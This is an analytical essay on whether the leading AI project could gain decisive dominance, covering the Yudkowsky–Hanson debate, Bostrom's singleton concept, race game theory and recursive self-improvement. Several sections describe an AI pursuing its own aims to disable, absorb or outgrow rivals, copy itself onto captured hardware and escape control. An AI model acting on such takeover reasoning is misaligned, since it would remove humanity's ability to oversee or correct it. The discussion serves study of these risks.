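# Would the strongest AI absorb or dominate the others? Zero-sum races and multipolar AI development

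## The claim that one AI will take over the rest, and its terms

Companies, universities and governments in many countries are building advanced AI, and people who study its future disagree about how widely the resulting power will spread. Some expect a race with a single winner, in which the first system to become far more capable than people also becomes far more capable than every other AI system. That system, or whoever controls it, could then shut the others down, absorb them or leave them behind for good. Others expect many developers to stay close behind one another, with none getting far enough ahead to rule the rest.

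Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI more intelligent than people, gave the sharpest version of the claim that a single AI would win. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability", and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He expected the resulting AI to be far smarter than anything else around and to soon deliver technology that people would need decades to develop, probably including molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules. A rival a few months behind would then face an opponent whose technology was, in effect, several decades ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already pointed out in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to keep everyone else from catching up.

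Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, stated the opposing case in *Superintelligence 7*, a post by Katja Grace (2014) for an online reading group. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or coalition. In his view, a small group with better technology does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage outweighs its small size, so larger groups overtake it. The small group will usually have sold or leased the technology before then, because wider use earns more money. Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. In the discussion below the post, he added that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold rise would leave it smaller than the world's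 militaries. He called such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

### What the words mean

A contest is *zero-sum* when one side's gain always equals the other sides' loss. Poker among friends is zero-sum because the players, taken together, leave with the same money they brought. A *winner-take-all* contest gives all or nearly all of the prize to the first to finish, but it need not be zero-sum. When two firms race to patent the same drug, the loser may get nothing, but patients gain whichever firm wins. Both firms can also end up worse off if they rush the trials and the drug harms people.

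A *pole* is an AI system, company or state that makes its own decisions and that no other can overrule. In a *unipolar outcome*, one pole can overrule all other systems, companies and states. In a *multipolar outcome*, several poles remain. The number of poles can differ from the number of developers. If a country has ten AI companies and its government can seize any of them or order it to stop, the country has ten developers but only one pole.

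*Singleton* is Bostrom's word for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. The concept covers far more than the winner of a race. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful machine as possible singletons, and he allows that one could form because everybody came to accept the same self-enforcing moral code. He thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton. His first reason is the long growth of political units from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies, so somebody could accept his forecast and still doubt that any AI project will beat the others.

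A *decisive strategic advantage*, also Bostrom's term, is a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. Bostrom separates having this advantage from using it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how an actor might gain one, proposes a stricter test that combines the two. The actor must have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while continuing its own development. Under this test, the same weapon can be decisive for one owner and useless to another. A germ that killed 99 per cent of humanity might serve a terrorist group, but no democratic government would release it. Bostrom's looser definition has the merit that critics must specify whether they doubt the ability or the will.

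*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, "hard" if very fast and "soft" if gradual. The usual reason for expecting a hard takeoff is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. A *clock-time lead* is how long a follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands now, however large or small the difference in ability. A six-month lead might separate two nearly equal systems in a takeoff that lasts decades, but in one that lasts a few weeks, the leader would have finished before the follower began. *Diffusion*, the spread of ideas, methods and models from the leader to others by publication, sale, copying or theft, works against any lead. In a conflict, much depends on the *offence–defence balance*, which is how cheap and quick attacking is compared with defending.

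### Who would win, and what winning would involve

"The strongest AI will take over" does not specify who would gain control. It may be the system itself, pursuing its own aims, in which case the company that built it loses along with everybody else. It may be the company, using a system that obeys it, or the state that controls the company. Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued that a large enough speed-up in AI progress would let the leading state lock in a monopoly on the technology and on military force (Shulman 2011). It could do so with far fewer resources and deaths than the United States would have needed to keep its nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949. He expected governments that foresaw this to push AI research forward and make sure they controlled it.

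A company would need a different kind of advantage than a state would. A state can show its weapons openly, and the threat alone may make others give way. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* observes that a company usually cannot do this, because a secret swarm of armed drones is useful to an AI laboratory only while the government does not know about it. The essay adds that weapons that are useful only while secret tend to cause more harm, because their owner has to fire them to benefit from them.

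The strongest AI may also not be a single actor, a possibility missing from all these readings. Grace points out that copies of one system could together achieve more than the rest of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different people and firms would control different copies. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. For example, a developer could sell its system to every government and company in the world, and in one sense dominate the market, while its customers used the system against each other.

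"Take over" is just as vague. It could mean that the leader *disables* its rivals by sabotaging their computers, attacking them physically or getting the law to forbid their work. Yudkowsky coined the phrase "pivotal act" for a benevolent version of this, in which the builders of a safe AI use it to halt all competing and possibly unsafe projects.

The leader might instead *absorb* its rivals. Among people, conquest destroys much of what the conqueror wants, since much of a person's productive capacity can't be separated from the person. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that maps the routes to a single ruling agent, explains that this may be less true of machines, because a victorious AI could copy itself onto captured hardware and use it as well as the previous owner did. The essay also describes absorption by negotiation. Suppose the weaker of two AI systems holds 30 per cent of their combined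 resources. It surrenders without a fight, and the stronger one rewrites its own goals to devote some share of the combined resources, from nothing to 30 per cent, to what the weaker one wanted. The weaker system then stops being a separate decision-maker, though some of its aims may survive.

Or the leader might *outgrow* the others without interfering with them. *Paths to singleton* sketches a version in which a project keeps its advances to itself and at some point stops using its AI to earn money and uses it only to improve the AI. Rivals carry on, but their share of the world's capability shrinks until they can no longer refuse the leader anything important.

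These routes have very different requirements. Christiano's 10,000-fold figure applies to outgrowing the world economy. A commenter on Grace's post, diegocaleiro, objected that a project could dominate the world without controlling half of its output, since a well-chosen fraction, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. This objection concerns the disabling route, which requires superiority in fewer things.

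### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good described the underlying mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual tasks could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, popularised the idea in the 1990s, and Yudkowsky was writing about its dangers by 2001.

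Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length in public over whether the explosion would happen in one place. They argued mostly on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and met for a live debate in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, published in 2013, collects the posts along with essays by Shulman and others. Yudkowsky expected one project to race ahead of everyone by improving itself, while Hanson expected growth spread over many projects. Hanson had worked as an AI researcher for nine years, and in remarks that Grace quotes, he recalled never having seen the choice of a system's overall design make a huge difference, compared with other reasonable designs. He said that getting many details right mattered more, and that researchers mostly rediscovered variations on what others had found. If AI improves like that, no single insight is large enough to put one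 team far ahead. Grace treats the question of whether such large insights exist as much the same as whether one project could open a wide gap.

The fullest treatment of the single-winner view is chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In Grace's summary, a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if its lead over the next project grows large enough, and a faster takeoff produces a larger lead. In past technology races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. Two projects may go through takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart if the process speeds up. An AI project might also avoid the disloyalty that can weaken human organisations.

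The chapter then raises a historical difficulty, which is that the United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use that position to rule the world, though some people urged it to. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which follows the chapter closely, names Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann as supporters of preventive nuclear war. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it. Some senior American officers still advocated preventive war in the following years. President Eisenhower said "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets," and rejected the idea because of the deaths it would cause.

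Bostrom answers that what restrained the Americans might not restrain a machine. People will not normally stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will not normally risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much. An AI might accept such gambles, because it might value each further gain as much as the last. Human conspirators also have to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power from the other forty, all of them can foresee that some faction of the sixty could later do the same to the rest. A machine that acts as a single agent has no factions to fear. Finally, a first strike in the 1940s would have killed enormous numbers of people, but a sufficiently superior power might disarm every other country without injuring anyone, and would then be much more tempted to do it.

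The first two of these reasons apply only to an AI system acting for itself, because a president or chief executive with an obedient AI is still cautious and still has colleagues to worry about. The argument from cost applies to every possible winner.

Since then the idea has moved into politics. Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that the United States and China would race for exclusive control of AI at or above human level, and President Trump's AI Action Plan refers to a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The technology has also changed. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that the earlier writers pictured a program that could revise itself quickly, whereas today's large language models need lengthy training. The paper concludes that a takeoff would therefore probably take months to years, during which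 several projects might advance together.

### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the single-winner view comes to this:

1. The prize goes to one. Advanced AI is worth so much more to whoever has it first that coming second is close to getting nothing.
2. A lead grows. AI that does AI research improves the leader faster than followers can copy it, so that a clock-time lead of months becomes a wide gap in ability.
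3. A lead becomes power over rivals. With its greater ability the leader can in fact disable, absorb or outgrow the others.
4. The leader uses that power.
5. Rivals cannot stop it. Neither other developers nor governments manage to strike first, combine against the leader, steal its work or take control of it in time.

If all five premises hold, the outcome is unipolar. The argument depends on all five, so someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the whole argument about a 33 per cent chance. The outcome could still be unipolar if a premise fails, since states might form a singleton by treaty, with no race and no winner. Premise 4 is easy to satisfy if the leader simply outgrows the rest, because it would never have to decide to attack.

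The "many developers" view mainly contradicts premise 2. If ideas, staff and models keep flowing from the leader to its followers, leads stay short and the gap in ability stays narrow. The view also contradicts premise 5, because numerous rivals close behind the leader have the means and the time to resist. Christiano's point about selling casts doubt on premise 1 as well, since a developer that leases its system to the world shares the benefits with its customers.

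The number of developers is not evidence against premise 3, and Christiano did not dispute the premise. In the discussion under Grace's post, he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would probably produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but he doubted that such changes would come. The number of AI developers cannot settle the matter alone, because its importance depends on the speed of takeoff. Twenty companies each a month behind the leader would be a serious check on it in a takeoff that lasts ten years, but hardly any check in one that lasts a week.

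## Whether the AI race is zero-sum

People who accept the first premise, that the prize goes to one developer, often call the race zero-sum. That is a stronger claim, and it contradicts the usual explanation of why developers race.

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or to hold back by working more slowly and testing more. The table gives invented payoffs for two versions of this choice, with the first developer's payoff listed first.

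| What they do | Ordinary race | Total | Zero-sum race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 42.5, 42.5 | 85 | 42.5, 42.5 | 85 |
| Only the first races | 60, −20 | 40 | 75, 10 | 85 |
| Only the second races | −20, 60 | 40 | 10, 75 | 85 |
| Both race | 5, 5 | 10 | 42.5, 42.5 | 85 |

In the ordinary race, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing brings 60 instead of 42.5 against a rival that holds back, and 5 instead of −20 against a rival that races. So both race and get 5 each, although each would get 37.5 more under an agreement to hold back that both could rely on. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The race is not zero-sum, because the developers' combined total falls from 85 when neither races to 40 when one does and 10 when both do. It feels zero-sum to them because each can see the other's progress turning into its own loss.

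In the zero-sum race, racing is still each side's best reply. If both race, they end up where they would have been if both had held back. No agreement can make both better off, because their payoffs always add up to the same total.

For the AI race to be zero-sum, racing would have to waste no money and add no risk of accident or war. Extra caution would have to be worthless, and the winner could produce nothing that also benefits the loser, such as a new medicine. Two sides in a zero-sum game rank all outcomes in opposite order, so a single outcome that both would dread, such as an AI that nobody can control, is enough to show that the race is not zero-sum.

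### What rivalry does to caution

The first well-known formal model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The chance of disaster depends on the winner's level of safety. Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how little safety it needs to give up to take the lead.

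Later models support the finding about numbers, with a qualification. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI laboratories competing for a commercial prize of fixed size, which makes that part of the game zero-sum. The laboratories also share the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy everybody's stake, and a laboratory that speeds up bears only part of the risk it adds. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on how much computing power each may devote to research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent.

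The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the model until its laboratories raced at that speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize. If the contest is removed first, before the other cause of haste, its removal closes over 90 per cent of the gap between the two catastrophe probabilities. Averaged over both orders of removal, it closes 65 per cent. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk instead, the figures are 69 and 44 per cent. Competition for a fixed prize can therefore cause most of the harm even in a game that everyone may lose.

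In Gan's model, adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the danger from the whole industry doesn't depend on how many there are. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed danger of its own, each may do less research as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear and they would slow to the pace of the common rule, but real publication is delayed and incomplete.

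*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to *Racing to the Precipice* about information. In the paper's model, two firms can change speed at any time, and risk arises only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. If a firm can hide its latest advances for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

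The difference comes from timing. Teams in the older model choose their level of safety once, so they can use knowledge about rivals only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can respond when a rival suddenly speeds up. Real developers also revise their plans all the time, so the newer model is the better guide on this point.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that a race can persist when progress benefits both sides. In their model, a firm gains more profit from its own advance than it loses from an equal advance by its rival. If an advance raised a firm's own profits by 3 per cent and lowered its rival's by 2 per cent, both firms would earn about 1 per cent more whenever they advanced together. When the risk of disaster is low, both still race at full speed. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be stable. At high risk, racing is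 no longer stable, and a firm that gets too far ahead of safety research pauses until the research or its rival catches up.

### When stopping is in a state's interest

States may care more than firms do about beating their rivals. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when a selfish state would benefit from a moratorium on superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. If the winner's AI stays under control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). If the AI escapes control, both states lose *C*, which can be larger than 1. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the loss from a disaster could not exceed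 the value of winning.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, meaning no risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, or a 15 per cent risk, but becomes more likely to win. The size of this advantage depends on technical uncertainty, σ. With two equally capable states and σ at 0.1, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. With σ at 0.2, the chance rises only to 68 per cent, because luck matters more.

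If the rival is pausing, a state should pause too once

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − *P*) − 1,

where *P* is its chance of winning when both make the same choice. For equal states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, this is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. Racing stops paying once an uncontrolled AI would be 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, provided that the rival pauses as well. Pausing while the rival races takes a much larger *C*. Working through the formulas for two equally capable states gives these thresholds:

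| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty σ | Mutual pause is stable from *C* = | Pausing alone pays from *C* = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. Between the two thresholds, each state does best by copying the other, so mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. If winning brings no advantage, neither state has a reason to race.

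The game is not zero-sum even in the top row, where *W* is 1 and the loser gets nothing. The states' payoffs add up to 1 if both pause and to an average of 0.85 − 0.3*C* if both race, which is negative once *C* exceeds about 2.8.

Unequal states behave differently. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, a leader that would win nine times out of ten if both states made the same choice should pause once *C* reaches about 1, even if its rival races. The rival should keep racing against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.7. At a *C* of 2, the leader should therefore pause while the rival races. This weakens the case that a front-runner must keep racing, since a state that is comfortably ahead is in the best position to be careful.

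The thresholds depend heavily on assumptions nobody can check. Roussel and colleagues based the 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead, a mutual pause in the top row would need a *C* of about 2.9. Their pause is also unusually attractive because one of the two states still eventually gets superintelligence, without any danger, whereas a long ban would give it to neither. The game also ends when the first superintelligence appears, so a defeated rival can't build a second, perhaps less safe one.

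Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards the thresholds, citing opinion polls, open letters from researchers and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is decent evidence that concern has grown, but it doesn't give a value of *C* for Washington or Beijing.

### The case that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say that an American race for superintelligence makes sense only if the first state to have it gains a decisive military advantage, and if states are rational and understand this. They accept both assumptions and argue against racing by examining what else those assumptions imply.

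Rivals that understand the stakes will see the project as a threat to their survival, and may attack it or steal its results before it is finished. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. To be decisive, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways to control it. If the owner keeps control, the few people in charge could use the system to overpower their own government as easily as a foreign one, which could end the liberal democracy the race was meant to protect.

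Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, two states that cooperate get 10 each and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should therefore cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and race if it expects the other to race. If it is unsure, cooperating has the higher expected payoff as long as it thinks the other is at least 11 per cent likely to cooperate. The developers in the table would also face a trust dilemma if a lone racer got less than 42.5 instead of 60.

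*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple rule for how much danger would produce this change. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing against a rival that has stopped is a mistake once the chance of doom exceeds 10 per cent. The threshold falls to 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50 per cent if doom is only as bad as winning is good. A commenter objected that the people who decide may value winning more than these ratios imply, because fast progress might save them from ageing and death.

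Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, disagrees with Katzke and Futerman and argues that racing is the best choice whatever others do. He considers the objection that a likely winner would prefer a race to restraint, and replies that catastrophe would harm winners too, that nobody knows beforehand who will win, and that leads may be temporary. As evidence that nobody knows who will win, he cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 matched leading systems in reasoning with far less computing power.

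Dasdan's answer about catastrophe undermines his conclusion that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. He says that the expected value of winning is negative even for the victor. If so, a developer whose rivals had all stopped should stop too, which would make the race a trust dilemma. His conclusion could still hold if developers ignore or discount the risk, which he admits is possible. The dispute is then mostly about what decision-makers believe.

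Someone who thinks the risk is small has little reason to accept either argument for restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which two players who both develop AI unsafely each earn 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, while two safe players each earn 59. If the risk of disaster is below about 13 per cent, both players do better by racing, so on these assumptions the race is positive-sum and a pause leaves everyone with less money.

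Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how restraint can fail even at higher risks. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that its superintelligence would escape control, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build. They would change their minds if they were confident that China would hold back too.

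### Who believes the prize goes to one

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts prominent people's public statements about what they expect from AI into three doctrines. According to the *dominance doctrine*, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise all opponents with few resources. According to the *extinction doctrine*, people will lose control of superintelligence, and humanity will then die out or permanently lose its power. According to the *replacement doctrine*, AI will take over much human work, but separate states and a recognisable economy will survive.

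For the dominance doctrine, they cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has written about turning a temporary lead into a durable one. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors compared a state that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Some of these people also fear losing control of AI. The conference version by Amadori and colleagues reproduces estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky puts it above 95 per cent. Hendrycks put it at 80 per cent in 2023, and Christiano and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton both put it at 50. Amodei's estimate is 10 to 25 per cent, including deliberate misuse, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance at zero.

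Whether one AI will dominate is a separate question from whether anyone will profit from it. Yudkowsky expects one system to overpower everything else and everyone to die, including its builders. Christiano doubts that one project will outgrow the rest of the world but still sees an even chance of disaster. Only someone who expects the winner to stay in control of its AI has much reason to race.

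The survey doesn't count how many experts hold each view, and two of its four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Its quotations also go out of date quickly. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support.

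### Wealth and relative power

The argument that the AI race is positive-sum starts from ordinary commerce. Customers share in the gains, as Christiano's point about selling implies, and rival companies can profit from the same market, as makers of cars and medicines do. A discovery that one laboratory publishes can help all the others. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which the country that comes second still gains, because it can adopt what the first has developed. The paper cites an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1–25.6 trillion a year to the world economy. A sum that large would leave plenty for those who come second, and trade could also make it costly for a leader to cut them off.

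The best reply is that governments compete for relative position as well as wealth. Suppose two countries each produce 100, and AI raises the first to 300 and the second to 200. The second is twice as rich as before, but its share of their combined output has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. Shares add to 100 per cent, so a contest over them is zero-sum however rich both countries become. If the countries might go to war, the second has reason to worry about its smaller share even though it is richer.

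In Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula, a firm gains 3 per cent from its own progress and loses 2 per cent from its rival's, so equal progress makes both firms richer. The contest becomes closer to zero-sum as the loss approaches the gain. If the two were the same size, equal progress would bring neither firm anything, and only the gap between them would matter. Rivalry between companies selling to a growing market is probably closer to the first case, and military rivalry between great powers closer to the second. The same AI race can therefore be positive-sum for two companies and nearly zero-sum for their governments.

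A country can have a smaller share, however, without being dominated. If it has a modest economy but nuclear missiles that can survive a first strike, it is very hard for anyone to overrule, so it remains a pole. Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would be decisive only if it removed this ability to retaliate. They add that "advantage is necessarily relative", so if AI improved military strength only gradually, other states could run their own projects and roughly keep up. A country that came second would then lose influence and income but keep its independence.

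The first premise therefore depends much more than it seems to on the premises about growing leads and power over rivals. The commercial prize can be divided, and second place in a large market may be worth a great deal. Second place is close to worthless only if the leader can get far enough ahead to overrule everyone else, which those other premises are supposed to establish.

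## How self-improvement could widen or close a lead

The second premise of the single-winner view is that recursive self-improvement would make an AI developer's lead grow. In most industries, a lead of a few months brings little more than extra sales. Whether an AI lead would grow depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next, how long a round takes, and how far behind the next developer is.

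### How the loop works

AI systems help researchers find better training methods, and better methods produce more capable systems from the same number of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which this loop would keep speeding up without extra staff or chips. It calls the quality of the methods *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system of a given ability. By one measure, the effort needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026.

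A gain in efficiency affects later research in two ways. It makes the next discovery harder or easier to find, and it yields more capable AI, which helps with the search. Progress then accelerates by itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

A 1 per cent gain in efficiency directly changes the pace of discovery by *a* per cent and raises AI ability by *c* per cent. A 1 per cent gain in AI ability raises the pace of discovery by *b* per cent.

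With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the sum is 0.8. Each gain then leads to a smaller proportional gain, and progress slows unless the developer keeps adding people and chips. If *b* rose to 1, the sum would be 1.2 and progress would speed up with the same staff and chips. If the sum were exactly 1, growth would be exponential and steady. Cunningham and colleagues note that in older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, which is why steady growth there has required more and more researchers.

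This loop might not lead to an intelligence explosion, though I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Even if a system did all the research by itself, discoveries could get harder faster than the system got better. Acceleration could also begin while people still do part of the work.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, *L* months later. If ability doubles every *d* months, the leader has 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's ability.

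| Clock-time lead | Doubling time | Leader's ability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1 month | 16 times |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 times |

If the self-improvement loop weakens, doubling times lengthen and the same four-month lead gives a smaller and smaller advantage. If the loop accelerates, that lead can become a very large advantage. For example, the leader's first doubling might take four months and each later one half as long as the one before. After seven and a half months, the leader would have doubled its ability four times, to 16 times its starting level, while a follower four months behind would not yet have finished its first doubling.

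These multiples depend on what is doubling. A system that can handle tasks 16 times as long is not necessarily 16 times as useful in a war or a market. The calculation also assumes that the lead in months stays the same, and the best-known argument about AI leads was wrong about this.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Christiano expected AI progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing together. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted this picture for the sake of argument but still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

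He started from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. A 30-year lead over everyone else would therefore have been enough for world conquest at several points in the past three centuries. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks to between three years and about four months, and leads of that size are fairly common in technology today.

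The lead would also have to last. In Kokotajlo's model, each project either publishes or hoards the ideas it discovers. It can use its own hoard and everything public. The project with the largest hoard can therefore use more ideas than any other project, so it discovers new ones slightly faster, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. This was his answer to the objection that a winner would have to out-innovate everyone else combined.

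He argued that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A leading AI company could also live on investors' money for years without selling its discoveries. In his scenario, a one-year lead narrows to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of progress at the old pace. By his own multiplier, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and at the low end the leader would fall far short of the 30 years it needed.

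Kokotajlo later withdrew the claim that the lead would probably last. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. A project that is 12 ideas ahead has a 12-month lead if its rival gains one idea a month. Once the rival gains ten a month, 12 ideas amount to a lead of 1.2 months, and the project would need to be 120 ideas ahead to keep its 12-month lead.

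If every project kept all its ideas to itself, the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart, which stay three seconds apart even as the distance between them grows. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration is like a wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance then grows only a little, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. In the last row of the table above, the lead has shrunk as fast as the doubling time, so the leader is still only twice as capable as its rival, as it was when the lead and the doubling time were both four months.

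How the lead changes depends heavily on the leader's share of the research. The next table extends Kokotajlo's model with invented numbers. The leader starts 12 ideas ahead, a one-year lead at the old pace, and then research speeds up. The last two columns show the leader's position after a year at the new pace, assuming nothing leaks and nobody rediscovers a hoarded idea.

| Public ideas a month | Leader's secret ideas a month | Follower's secret ideas a month | Lead in ideas | Lead in clock time |
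|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 2.7 months |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 48 | 6.9 months |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 24 | 2.7 months |

Kokotajlo still guesses that a single company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The middle row gives this guess some support, since a lead of almost seven months is near the bottom of the range he thought sufficient. But the lead falls to under three months if the follower has a few secrets of its own.

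Kokotajlo stands by his claims that a lead of a few months to three years would be enough for a decisive advantage in a fast-moving world, and that such leads are common. He tentatively thinks such an advantage is more likely with AI than in earlier technological revolutions, because spying and leaks may not keep pace. Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull ahead in this way, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might gain control of a government through lobbying and activism, without having to fight it.

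One reader asked whether the power to take over depends on the lead in ideas rather than in months. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". If 120 secret ideas are enough to defeat everyone, a leader that already has them is still dangerous after the world speeds up, even though its lead in months has shrunk sharply. The retraction therefore shows that faster progress alone will not make an ordinary lead decisive, but it doesn't show that a decisive lead would disappear.

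### Whether the rounds could come fast enough

The leader would pull far ahead only if its ability doubled several times before the next developer reached the same point. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a developer four months ahead might finish one round of training before its rival starts. Today's models produce at most a few thousand word fragments a second, compared with the billions of operations a computer processor performs, and they need new chips and electricity that take months or years to supply.

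The returns to each round of self-improvement may also be poor. Improving a language model by equal steps takes ever larger multiples of computing power, and past progress in AI has relied on rapid growth in staff and spending. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, because adding AI agents to a problem also adds repetition and waste.

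A self-improvement loop can also stall after early gains. Cunningham and colleagues consider training that requires two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both use the same amount of computing power at first, making one ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45 per cent, and even reducing its use to zero would cut the total only by half. They expect such "growth spurts", with AI helping most where results are easy to check. A leader could therefore advance quickly in mathematics and programming but gain much less in the messier skills it would need to overrule anyone. Some improvements in method also work only at large scale, so a leader might have to wait for more chips before it could use them.

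The argument from past spending is weaker than it looks, because self-improving AI would itself provide growing inputs. Each better system adds to the supply of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. If that relationship holds, using AI to triple research effort would also triple efficiency.

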